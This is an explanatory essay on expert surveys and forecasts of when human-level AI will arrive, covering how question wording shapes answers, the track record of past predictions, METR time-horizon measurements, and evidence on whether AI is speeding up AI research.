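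Some of the difference may have other causes. Only 12 to 15 experts answered the question about Bostrom, five of them AI specialists, while 59 experts answered the later one about labour. The Institute didn't reward accuracy in the later questionnaire. ChatGPT came out while people were filling it in, but that should have raised their answers rather than lowered them.

We can't learn much about experts in general from groups this small. If three of 12 experts had given very different answers, the median could have moved by a decade or more. The tournament is more useful as evidence that similar people, thinking hard about the same technology, will give very different probabilities depending on what has to exist for the predicted event to count as having happened.

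### Predicting what other people will say

Definitions of human-level AI are so hard to apply that the Institute often asks forecasters to predict someone's future judgement instead. For example, it gave its standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. It then asked what share of the panel would later pick each scenario as the closest to what had happened.

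The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The Institute's report originally presented this, wrongly, as the chance experts gave to rapid progress. A commenter on an online forum criticised the report for this, and the pseudonymous blogger titotal later published a full explanation of the mistake.

A forecaster's expected share of the panel depends on three things: the chance *p* that the rapid scenario really is the closest, the share *a* who would choose it in that case, and the share *b* who would choose it anyway if it wasn't:

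Expected share = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

Three forecasters with completely different opinions could all answer 23%:

| Chance that progress is rapid | Share who say so if it is | Share who say so if it isn't | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Doesn't matter | 23% | 23% |
| 25% | 80% | 4% | 23% |
| 60% | 35% | 5% | 23% |

The first is certain that progress won't be rapid but thinks nearly a quarter of her colleagues will exaggerate it. The third thinks rapid progress is more likely than not but expects the panel to split almost evenly about what to call it. Nobody can infer either expert's belief from the 23% figure.

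Another problem is that each scenario contained several claims about what AI would be able to do. A panellist in 2030 has to pick the closest scenario, even if half of its claims turn out to be false, so a forecast that panellists will choose the rapid scenario is much weaker than a forecast that everything in it will come true.

The Institute corrected its report and *Introducing LEAP*, the forum post that announced the panel. Both now say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to consider the rapid scenario the closest match, and that this scenario "matches some of these claims".

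The Institute's question about AGI also relies on the panel's judgement, but it doesn't have the same flaw. Forecasters give the chance that *most* panellists will agree that AGI exists. That will either happen or not, so 80% is an ordinary probability. But the forecast is still about what the panel will say, and if panellists keep raising their standards as AI improves, AGI could arrive years before most of them agree that it exists.

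### "More than 25 years"

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, wrote *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity* for *MIT Technology Review*. He was unhappy with the attention Müller and Bostrom's survey had attracted, and he polled a different group, the Fellows of AAAI, who are senior researchers the association has honoured for their work.

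Etzioni asked when "we" would achieve superintelligence. He used Bostrom's definition, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. The 80 Fellows who replied could choose from four answers:

| Answer | Share of Fellows |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni added the last two together and concluded that 92.5% of the Fellows thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon.

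Allan Dafoe, who studies the politics of AI, and Stuart Russell, the textbook author, published a reply in the same magazine. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, yet he was one of the best-known researchers warning about the danger. He and Dafoe objected that Etzioni had never asked the Fellows whether superintelligence was a threat, and had only decided that anything more than 25 years away was too distant to foresee. They said Etzioni could just as well have announced that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable.

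That headline would have been wrong too, because someone can tick a range of years without being certain. But Dafoe and Russell were right that the two surveys don't conflict. In 2016, "more than 25 years" meant after 2041. Müller and Bostrom's most cited authors didn't give even HLMI a 50% chance until 2050, and superintelligence is a much higher standard. If HLMI did arrive, their median estimate was a 5% chance that machines would greatly surpass people in most professions within two years, and a 50% chance within 30. Someone with those views would also have ticked "more than 25 years".

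Etzioni fairly objected that so many of Müller and Bostrom's responses came from AGI enthusiasts. But his own question collected less information than theirs. A Fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 had to tick the same box as one who expected it in 2900, and a Fellow who saw a 40% chance of it by 2041 had to tick the same box as one who saw a 1% chance.

### How many experts say "never"

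A quarter of Etzioni's Fellows chose "never", compared with 4% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents for the 50% year. The Fellows were asked about a more powerful machine, and they could not answer that it was possible but unlikely.

The organisers of the AI@50 conference in 2006 got very different shares of "never" from the same audience on one day, depending on the question. Asked for the earliest date at which machines could simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence, 50 of 123 people (41%) answered "never". Only 15 of 110 (14%) gave that answer to a question about when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to build a machine simulation of human thought. "Every other aspect" may have made people think of feelings or creativity, while the second question sounded like an ordinary problem in brain science.

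Vael Gates's 97 interviews in 2022 are the best source on what researchers mean by "never", because Gates could ask follow-up questions. Thirty of the 97 said at some point that very general AI would never happen, but nine of them also gave a date. The other 21, or 22% of all those interviewed, said only "never".

The figure could reasonably be 22% or 31%, depending on how the nine are counted. Some may have changed their minds as they talked. Others may have meant that present methods would never work, then given a date by which new ones might. The transcript tags don't show how firmly people believed what they said or whether they would have said it again later.

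The tags also depend on the judgement of whoever reads the transcript. If a researcher says, "I just don't see it happening," one reader might tag this as "never" and another as a comment about the next few decades. Questionnaire answers are easier to sort, but respondents can't explain what they meant.

The sample is also small. Even if the 97 interviewees were a random sample of researchers, a result of 22% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way.

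In the newest poll, far fewer people said "never". The news site Cybernews questioned 103 authors of AI papers between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the results, only four of them (3.9%) thought AGI was unachievable. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training.

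Under that definition, 22.3% thought AGI already existed. Another 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. The median answer was therefore three to five years, or 2029 to 2031. That is much earlier than any date in the table of surveys, but the definition leaves out physical work and the sample was small.

Of the same researchers, 52.4% said that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. About two thirds had said that it already existed or was no more than five years away, so at least 19 people must have given both answers. Researchers who doubt present methods evidently don't always choose a distant date.

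### Who was asked

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security polled attendees, most of them leaders or prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields. Among the 59 who allowed their answers to be published, the median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. The mean was 2034, so hardly anyone can have given a very distant year. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, by contrast, the median 50% year was 2040 and the mean was 2081.

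People choose to work on AI safety partly because they think powerful AI is coming, so a group of the field's leaders will naturally give early dates. They may also know more about recent progress than most researchers do. We can't distinguish between these explanations using the poll alone. Comparing it with AI Impacts' date of 2042 doesn't help either, because the researchers in that survey answered 14 months earlier and were forecasting a machine that can also do physical work.

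AI Impacts thinks its survey probably includes too few people from the companies that build the most capable models, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where it finds its names, as Portfolio notes. But adding them might not change the result much. If they made up a tenth of the sample and gave HLMI a 90% chance by 2042, while everyone else gave it 50%, the average would rise only to 54%.

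Company staff do seem to expect much more of AI than other people do. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, compared the company's staff with American adults. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-worthy discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then.

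The second comparison partly reflects differences between the two groups' jobs. Many of Anthropic's staff write software, which AI already does well, while many other workers drive, cook or nurse. A programmer and a nurse could agree about the future of AI and still give different answers about their own jobs. The Nobel question is about the same event for everyone, so the gap of 52 percentage points in its answers is better evidence of a real disagreement.

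The public has sometimes been less doubtful than the experts. In 2017, Walsh put his questions to both researchers and readers of an article about AI. The readers' median year for HLMI was 2039, while the researchers' was 2061. In the Institute's more recent work with LEAP, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of forecasts. The contrast may be due more to Walsh's choice of readers than to any change of opinion, since people who choose to read an article about AI are hardly typical of the public.

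Superforecasters' and experts' forecasts have also switched order. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than experts did. By the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that they expected it slightly earlier. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, their median was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. Superforecasters also expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the experts said 2030 and the public said 2037. The 2022 and 2026 AGI dates don't measure how much either group has changed its forecast, because the Institute used a different definition in 2022 and didn't ask people to assume arrival before 2100.

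In AI Impacts' 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, AI researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took it in North America, although both groups had published at the same conferences and answered the same question. The gap was especially wide in 2016, when the Asian group forecast HLMI in 30 years and the North American group in 74.

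## How far experts' years can be trusted

Some forecasts of human-level AI are old enough that their dates have passed, so they can already be checked, unlike a forecast for 2042. Since 2016, researchers have also forecast smaller achievements, some of which have now happened.

### What computer scientists expected in 1972

Some of the earliest AI researchers promised human-level AI within about twenty years, and people often say that researchers have done so ever since. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, attributes the early promises partly to a belief that a few principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour and that chess would reveal them. All six published predictions from before 1980 in AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* put human-level AI less than 30 years away.

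The poll that Donald Michie reported gives a different picture. Respondents apparently had five options for how long it would take:

| Years until human-level AI | Answers |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 |
| 20 | 17 |
| 50 | 19 |
| More than 50 | 25 |

Müller and Bostrom print these figures as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they are probably numbers of people. The median answer was 50 years, or 2022. Grace (2015) points out in *Michie and overoptimism* that this was a longer wait than in almost every later survey. When she wrote, almost three quarters of the answers could still have come true. The date for the 50-year answers has since passed, so only the 25 people who expected a longer wait could still be right.

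ChatGPT came out in 2022, so someone who thinks chatbots have the intelligence of a human adult could call the 50-year group remarkably accurate. If human-level AI has to do all human work, that group was too optimistic. The options were also far apart, so anyone who expected a wait of 35 years had to choose 20 or 50. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* adds that Michie said very little about the method and may not have run the poll himself.

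The poll may look more cautious than the published predictions because people who expect AI soon are keener to say so in public. AI Impacts (2015) compared seven surveys with public statements by similar people. About half of the surveys gave later dates than the statements, typically by around a decade, and the rest gave roughly the same dates.

### Always twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed 95 dated predictions going back to the 1950s. The predictions often differed by fifty years. Of the 62 predictions they counted as expert, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 they counted as non-expert. They concluded that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts' and like those that had already failed. They rejected the theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying, because only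 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

AI Impacts later found mistakes behind both of their main conclusions. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains that they had misread a column in their spreadsheet. The label "expert authority" described how someone had reached a prediction, not whether that person was an expert. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by the forecaster's field:

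| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

These groups are small, but they don't look alike. AGI researchers and futurists were the ones who most often said "about twenty years".

A subtler problem with the comparison with failed predictions is that short predictions have more chances to fail by any given date. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, equal numbers of people predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By the end of 2010, all three 10-year predictions have failed, but only two of the 20-year ones and one of the 30-year ones. Half of the failures are therefore 10-year predictions, though only a third of all predictions were. Failed predictions should be shorter on average than the rest even if forecasters never change their habits, so a close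 match between failed predictions and the rest doesn't show that people are repeating old mistakes.

AI Impacts compared predictions from before and after 2000 more directly and found that both groups put AI about equally far ahead. That suggests forecasters weren't learning much from events, but it doesn't prove they were unreasonable. Someone who gives human-level AI a steady 3% chance of arriving each year will have a median year about 23 years away, whether she is asked in 1980 or in 2010. Her answers are consistent, though she isn't using any information about AI.

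### Laundry, poker and school essays

In 2016, AI Impacts also asked researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a best-selling novel. In 2023, the blogger Scott Alexander checked the answers in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The researchers had predicted six milestones too early and six too late. They had correctly picked 2023 as the year AI would be able to write a high-school history essay.

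AI Impacts asked about the same milestones again in the summer of 2022, and the answers were much worse:

| Milestone | Date given in 2016 | Date given in 2022 | When AI did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Answer questions that have no definite right answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
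| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best people at the game *Angry Birds* | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best people | 2021 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |

The surveyed researchers predicted that AI would take years to reach the poker and Python milestones, but it had already reached both. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed and reached five more milestones, which they had expected to take between four and ten years.

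Alexander counted nine milestones that came earlier than the 2022 group had expected and none that came later. None could have been late by 2023, because the earliest date the group gave for any milestone was 2024. But the researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as they did. If all 32 milestones had had a 10% chance, only about three should have arrived.

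The researchers were also bad at guessing the order in which AI would reach the milestones. Alexander puts the correlation between the expected and actual order at only 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match. Both groups expected *Angry Birds* to be among the first milestones reached.

Graders can also disagree about which milestones have been reached. Zhang and colleagues count a 2020 system as having beaten people at Atari games, but Alexander doesn't. Zhang's team calculates that the 2016 group expected about four milestones to be reached by the start of 2022, and counts only two that were. By that count the group was slightly too optimistic, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

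Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament were also clearly wrong about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts expected it in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, a Google system did it in July 2025.

### From benchmarks to human-level AI

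A miss like this could be used to correct the forecasts for human-level AI, but only by assuming that experts' waits are all too long by the same proportion. In this case, experts expected eight years and it took three. In 2023, the AI Impacts respondents expected to wait 24 years for HLMI. Three eighths of that is nine years, which would move the date to 2032.

But that correction relies on a milestone that happened to come early. The 2016 group expected AI to fold laundry well in about five years, and it still couldn't after seven, so a correction based on laundry would make the date later. Laundry may also matter more, because HLMI arrives only when machines master the last task. If the last task is roofing, in 2050, then mastering mathematics in 2025 rather than 2030 doesn't change the date, unless machines that are good at mathematics help people automate roofing.

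Researchers don't seem to link their forecasts for specific milestones to their forecasts for human-level AI. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues' respondents gave earlier dates than the 2016 group for 13 of 18 milestones. Their date for a top score in the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates, was 29 years earlier, and their date for a best-selling novel was 25 years earlier. Yet the date for human-level AI hardly changed, moving from 2058 to 2060 when Zhang and colleagues used the same method to combine each group's answers. People who gave early dates for milestones also didn't reliably give early dates for human-level AI.

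Many of these researchers may never have worked out what would have to happen before human-level AI arrives, which would also explain why a question's wording affects their answers so much. A less likely explanation is that they thought novels and competitions had little to do with human-level AI. The misses on milestones are therefore a good reason to be less sure of experts' dates for human-level AI, but they are a poor guide to how far to move those dates.

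### Why knowing how to build AI doesn't tell you when

People who train AI models find out within days or weeks whether a new method works, and after a few hundred attempts they have good instincts about what to try next. They get no such practice at predicting when human-level AI will arrive, because it will arrive at most once. Armstrong and Sotala draw on research into expert judgement, which finds that experts do well on repeated tasks with quick feedback and badly on unique tasks without it.

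Some experts can predict distant events very well. Astronomers, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute points out, can date eclipses centuries ahead. But they know the laws that govern the moon's movement, and human decisions don't affect when an eclipse happens. The date of human-level AI depends not only on research but also on investment, chip supply and politics, which training in machine learning does little to help experts predict.

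Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish progress by "grind" from progress by "insight". Grind means a lot of work of a familiar kind, which people can forecast fairly well. Even video games usually come out within a reasonable time of the announced date. Insight means an idea that nobody has had yet. The mathematicians who know most about the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture, rarely say when someone will prove it, even though they know exactly what they are trying to prove. Forecasting is harder still for AI researchers who think an insight is missing, because they usually can't say what it is.

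A forecaster who dates human-level AI by extending a trend in computing power assumes that steady work will be enough, without any new insight. Her date is only as reliable as her reasons for that assumption, and Armstrong and Sotala found that many forecasters gave none.

### When the date jumps

The date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in AI Impacts' expert surveys moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. A small change of opinion can produce a jump of that size, so it doesn't necessarily mean that there was a dramatic discovery or that the respondents had no idea when HLMI would arrive.

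A forecaster might expect human-level AI between 2030 and 2040 if present methods are enough, and between 2060 and 2100 if they aren't, with every year in each period equally likely. At first she gives present methods a 45% chance of being enough, which puts her median year at about 2064. Then she tries ChatGPT and raises the chance to 55%. Her median moves 25 years, to 2039, although her probability of human-level AI by 2050 rises by only ten percentage points. Comparing probabilities for a fixed year is therefore a better way to see how much people have changed their minds.

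Experts probably changed their estimates in 2023 at least partly because they had learned something, since the change followed an obvious piece of news and went in the direction you would expect from that news. Some of the change may have come from researchers catching up on developments they had missed, such as those in poker.

Zhang and colleagues found a shift that is harder to explain as learning. They resurveyed people from the 2016 survey and could match 49 of them to their old answers. In three years, the group's date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, while other researchers moved their dates for most milestones earlier. With so few people, the change could easily be chance. Larger surveys have a different weakness, because they mostly question new people each time. Only about 45 of the roughly 740 respondents in 2022 had also taken part in 2016.

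Luke Muehlhauser, who studied forecasts for Open Philanthropy, similarly writes in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (2015) that he sometimes persuaded people in conversation that part of their reasoning was wrong, but their date rarely changed. Their dates apparently didn't depend on the reasons they gave, and he suspected the same was true of his own.

Forecast dates also move on Metaculus, a website where thousands of people make forecasts and receive scores for accuracy. It gives more weight to forecasters who have done well before. One of its questions is about "weakly general AI", a system that can pass a school-leaving exam, interpret ambiguous sentences, play video games, pass for human in conversation and explain its choices. A harder question also requires the system to have expert-level knowledge, pass programming interviews and assemble a Lego set.

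A date like this can move later even if nobody has become more pessimistic. Suppose that at the start of 2025 a forecaster is certain that such a system will arrive within five years and thinks each year is equally likely. Her median is the middle of 2027. If the system hasn't arrived by the start of 2026, four equally likely years remain, and her median moves to the start of 2028. A median that moves six months later over a year is no sign that AI has slowed down. A larger shift might be, but it might also mean that forecasters have begun to doubt that anyone will bother to run all the tests.

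Others can check Metaculus's record. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions from the site, 56 of them about AI. It compared the site's forecasts with a simple formula based on how often similar things had happened. The forecasts beat the formula, but their advantage on AI questions was only about 70% as large as on questions overall. Most Metaculus questions are also about the next month or year, so doing well on them is weak evidence of skill at forecasting decades ahead.

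### Refusing to answer

Given this record, an expert might reasonably decline to give a date. When Müller and Bostrom invited Hubert Dreyfus to take part, he replied, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." He thought talk of imminent superintelligence ignored the failure of all work in AI, and that even writing such a questionnaire was a waste of time.

Dreyfus was right that a question can make an event sound likelier than it is, but the form let him answer "never". By refusing to answer, he removed one of the most sceptical answers from the results, which made the experts as a group look more hopeful.

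A better argument for refusing to give a year is that people tend to repeat the number without its caveats. An expert who says "2045, but I'm really guessing" may find only "2045" in the newspaper. Müller and Bostrom stress that they wanted to "gauge the perception" of experts, not to produce well-founded predictions. Yet a few lines later they use the results to argue for research into the effects of superintelligence.

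People who refuse to estimate the probability of human-level AI still have to make decisions that depend on it. Suppose a government could spend $1 billion on retraining schemes that would save $20 billion if human-level AI arrived by 2040, and nothing otherwise. The schemes are worth the money if the chance is above 5%. An official who doesn't spend the money because nobody can know the probability is acting as if it were below 5%. If she stated that estimate, other people could challenge it.

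For a decision like that, "somewhere between 10% and 50%" is a good enough answer. If the schemes cost $6 billion, the chance would have to be above 30% to justify them. That falls inside the range, so the rough answer would not be enough to decide. An expert who can't narrow the range should say so instead of choosing a number in the middle.

When asked in 2015 what was known about the timing of HLMI, Muehlhauser wrote "Very little", but he gave a 70% chance that it was between 10 and 120 years away. He called this range unstable and thought that on another day he might have said 15 to 90. His estimate is too vague for planning around a particular year, but it does rule out being confident of either 2020 or "never".

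### What a group's date can be used for

A large survey is a good way to find out what researchers think. It can show that an early date isn't a fringe opinion, or that a confident claim about what "the experts" expect is false. If it is repeated with the same wording, it can also show whether opinion is changing. For someone who hasn't studied the arguments, the group's date is a more sensible starting point than the opinion of one expert they happened to hear.

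The median year is much less useful as an estimate of the true date. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) notes that many individual forecasts must be wrong by decades, because they disagree by decades, but that the group could still be informative. This depends on people's mistakes being independent. If 2,778 people were each wrong by about 30 years in random directions, the median would typically be wrong by less than a year. But if they all shared a mistake of 15 years, the median would be wrong by about 15 years, however many people took part.

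Researchers probably share some mistakes, since they read the same papers and react to the same products. AI Impacts suspects that optimists are more likely to go into the field, which would make experts' dates too early, by around two decades in the most optimistic groups. The 2022 milestones suggest that experts' dates are too late. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so it makes sense to widen the range on both sides of the group's date.

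The median year is a poor deadline for preparing. According to the latest AI Impacts forecast, a school that waits until 2042 to change what it teaches has an even chance of being too late.

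## The evidence on the points that divide the views

Some of the claims behind experts' forecasts of human-level AI can be tested, although the forecasts can't settle when it will arrive. People who expect it sooner and people who expect it later disagree about whether AI that does well on tests can do real jobs, whether AI research is speeding itself up, whether today's AI lacks something essential, and whether companies can keep adding computing power. Much of the newest evidence comes from AI companies, which choose what to publish.

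### Do test results carry over to real work?

People who predict early dates expect progress on tests to lead to similar progress in real work after a short delay. Narayanan, Naam and others who doubt those dates expect a wide gap to remain between AI's test results and its performance in real work, because tests leave out much of what makes a job hard.

Both sides argue most about METR's time horizon. To measure it, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks, records how long they take, and has an AI agent try each task six times. It then fits a curve for the agent's chance of success, which has this form:

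*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the chance of success is 50%.

The 50% success rate that defines METR's time horizon is an average over very different tasks. METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

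In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Using a revised set of tasks, METR (2026) found that it had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The horizon grows less than fourfold a year at the seven-month rate and about 17-fold at the 89-day rate.

The newest values are the least certain. Changing the tasks alone raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. That is a more than 12-fold difference, equivalent to well over a year of progress at the rate since 2023. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks.

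The trend has still surprised people who follow it closely. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR's central estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. Cotra didn't take that number literally, but she thought her forecast already looked much too cautious (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

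The objection that the tasks are unlike real work would remain even if they were measured better. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR acknowledges: a computer scores every task, the AI doesn't have to deal with anyone else, and few tasks penalize mistakes or limit resources. METR adds that the people it times are new to the project, so they take longer than an employee who knows it. It also found that AI did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when the scoring was automatic.

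Witkin concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers. That goes too far, because OpenAI has found rapid progress on real tasks too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, gives the company's own estimates of how often AI agents complete its researchers' tasks unaided:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks that take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
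| Success on tasks that take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Length at which agents succeed 50% of the time | About 50 minutes | About 2¼ hours |
| Length at which agents succeed 80% of the time | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The last two rows come from fitting METR's curve to the two success rates for each month, counting the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, and are not OpenAI's own figures. On that calculation, the 50% length doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend, while the 80% length grew by less than a third in seven months. Each curve is fitted to only two points, so the exact minutes are not reliable, especially for lengths far below both points.

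But Naam reaches a similar result from OpenAI's data. After allowing for vague or impossible tasks, he puts the 80% length at 16 minutes and finds that it has grown far more slowly than test-based forecasts implied. For Google, he puts it at about nine minutes. Estimates based on test scores are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so it could close quickly if AI improved as fast at real work as it does on tests. The slow growth at 80% is therefore a bigger problem for early dates than the gap itself. On METR's tests, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at about the same rate. If the 80% horizon grows more slowly in real work, AI could keep getting more useful to researchers who can discard its failures without becoming reliable enough for an employer to let it do a job unsupervised.

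Scores can also depend on the software around the model. In ARC-AGI-3, an AI has to work out the rules and goals of simple, unfamiliar games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% with software that preserved its earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations.

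That software affected the score more than the model's reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the second set-up even with its reasoning effort set to "none". TNW also admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with an older model's 7.8%, which came from the first set-up. OpenAI had already objected to the first set-up. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard, but the older model solved all six levels with OpenAI's software.

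The first set-up is fairer for comparing companies' models, but the second is a better guide to what AI could do at work, because an employer would use whatever software helped most.

OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems. The result shouldn't change many minds about jobs, since people who predict late dates mostly accept that AI is improving fast at problems with checkable answers.

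A better test would be whether agents can complete real tasks with high reliability. If OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the company's four-to-eight-hour tasks by the end of 2027, people who expect a lasting gap should move their dates much earlier. If the real tasks that agents complete 80% of the time were still under half an hour long by then, while the length of the tasks they complete in tests had grown another tenfold, nobody should use METR's trend to date human-level AI.

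### Is AI research speeding itself up?

People who predict an early date for human-level AI expect each generation of AI to shorten the work on the next. Those who predict a later date agree that AI helps researchers but expect the gains to level off, because research also takes experiments, chips and good judgement.

METR's investigation of Anthropic provides the most direct evidence so far, comparing the company's pace in October 2026 with its pace between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports most of the estimates below. The one for Claude Opus 5.5 comes from Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A system card is a company's technical report on a model.

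| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|
| Informal staff polls about their own work | Up to 12 times | Anthropic's staff |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times | Anthropic |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times | Anthropic |
| Trend in Anthropic's index of test scores | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) | METR, using Anthropic's data |
| All the evidence together | About 2 times (1.3 to 3) | METR, using Anthropic's data |

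METR's 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 for Haiku because METR included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could see steady progress with a single jump, at Claude Mythos. The evidence of a lasting acceleration therefore depends heavily on models that outsiders can't test. The index also covers only work that is easy to check. METR warns that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive.

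METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, which fits the factor of about 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues calculated for AI's contribution. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted.

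Naam is less convinced, because he thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Anthropic's redactions keep outsiders from settling the dispute. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic who wrote that the report "is missing too much". Cotra is alarmed by the findings but also wants far more concrete evidence.

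Even the 12-fold speed-up that some staff reported is compatible with a company-wide figure of 1.7. Suppose AI takes over a share *f* of the work and does it *s* times as fast, while the rest takes as long as before. The whole then speeds up by:

1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

If AI does 45% of the work 12 times as fast, research as a whole goes 1.7 times as fast. If AI did that 45% instantly, research would go only 1.8 times as fast. To speed research up much more, AI has to take over kinds of work that people still do.

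OpenAI's figures give some idea of which research tasks are left to automate. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that the agents completed 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analytical ones, but still struggled to plan experiments and judge research.

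METR has begun to test models' judgement directly, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new results. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI that can't design a useful test is probably not ready to decide what a laboratory should study next.

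OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled person several days. But OpenAI's agents were not yet reliable. By the company's own estimate, they still failed at almost two thirds of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October.

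Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen of them expected, roughly, that AI would become good at coding first and that research would follow easily. One said that a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D" (machine learning research and development). OpenAI's results fit this order less well, since its agents do better at communication than at some kinds of programming.

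Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some of whom they found by searching for papers on terms such as "intelligence explosion", so the group probably included unusually many people who took the idea seriously. Even in this group, university researchers were more doubtful about explosive growth than researchers at leading companies. The interviews are better evidence of how researchers picture the process than of how likely that process is.

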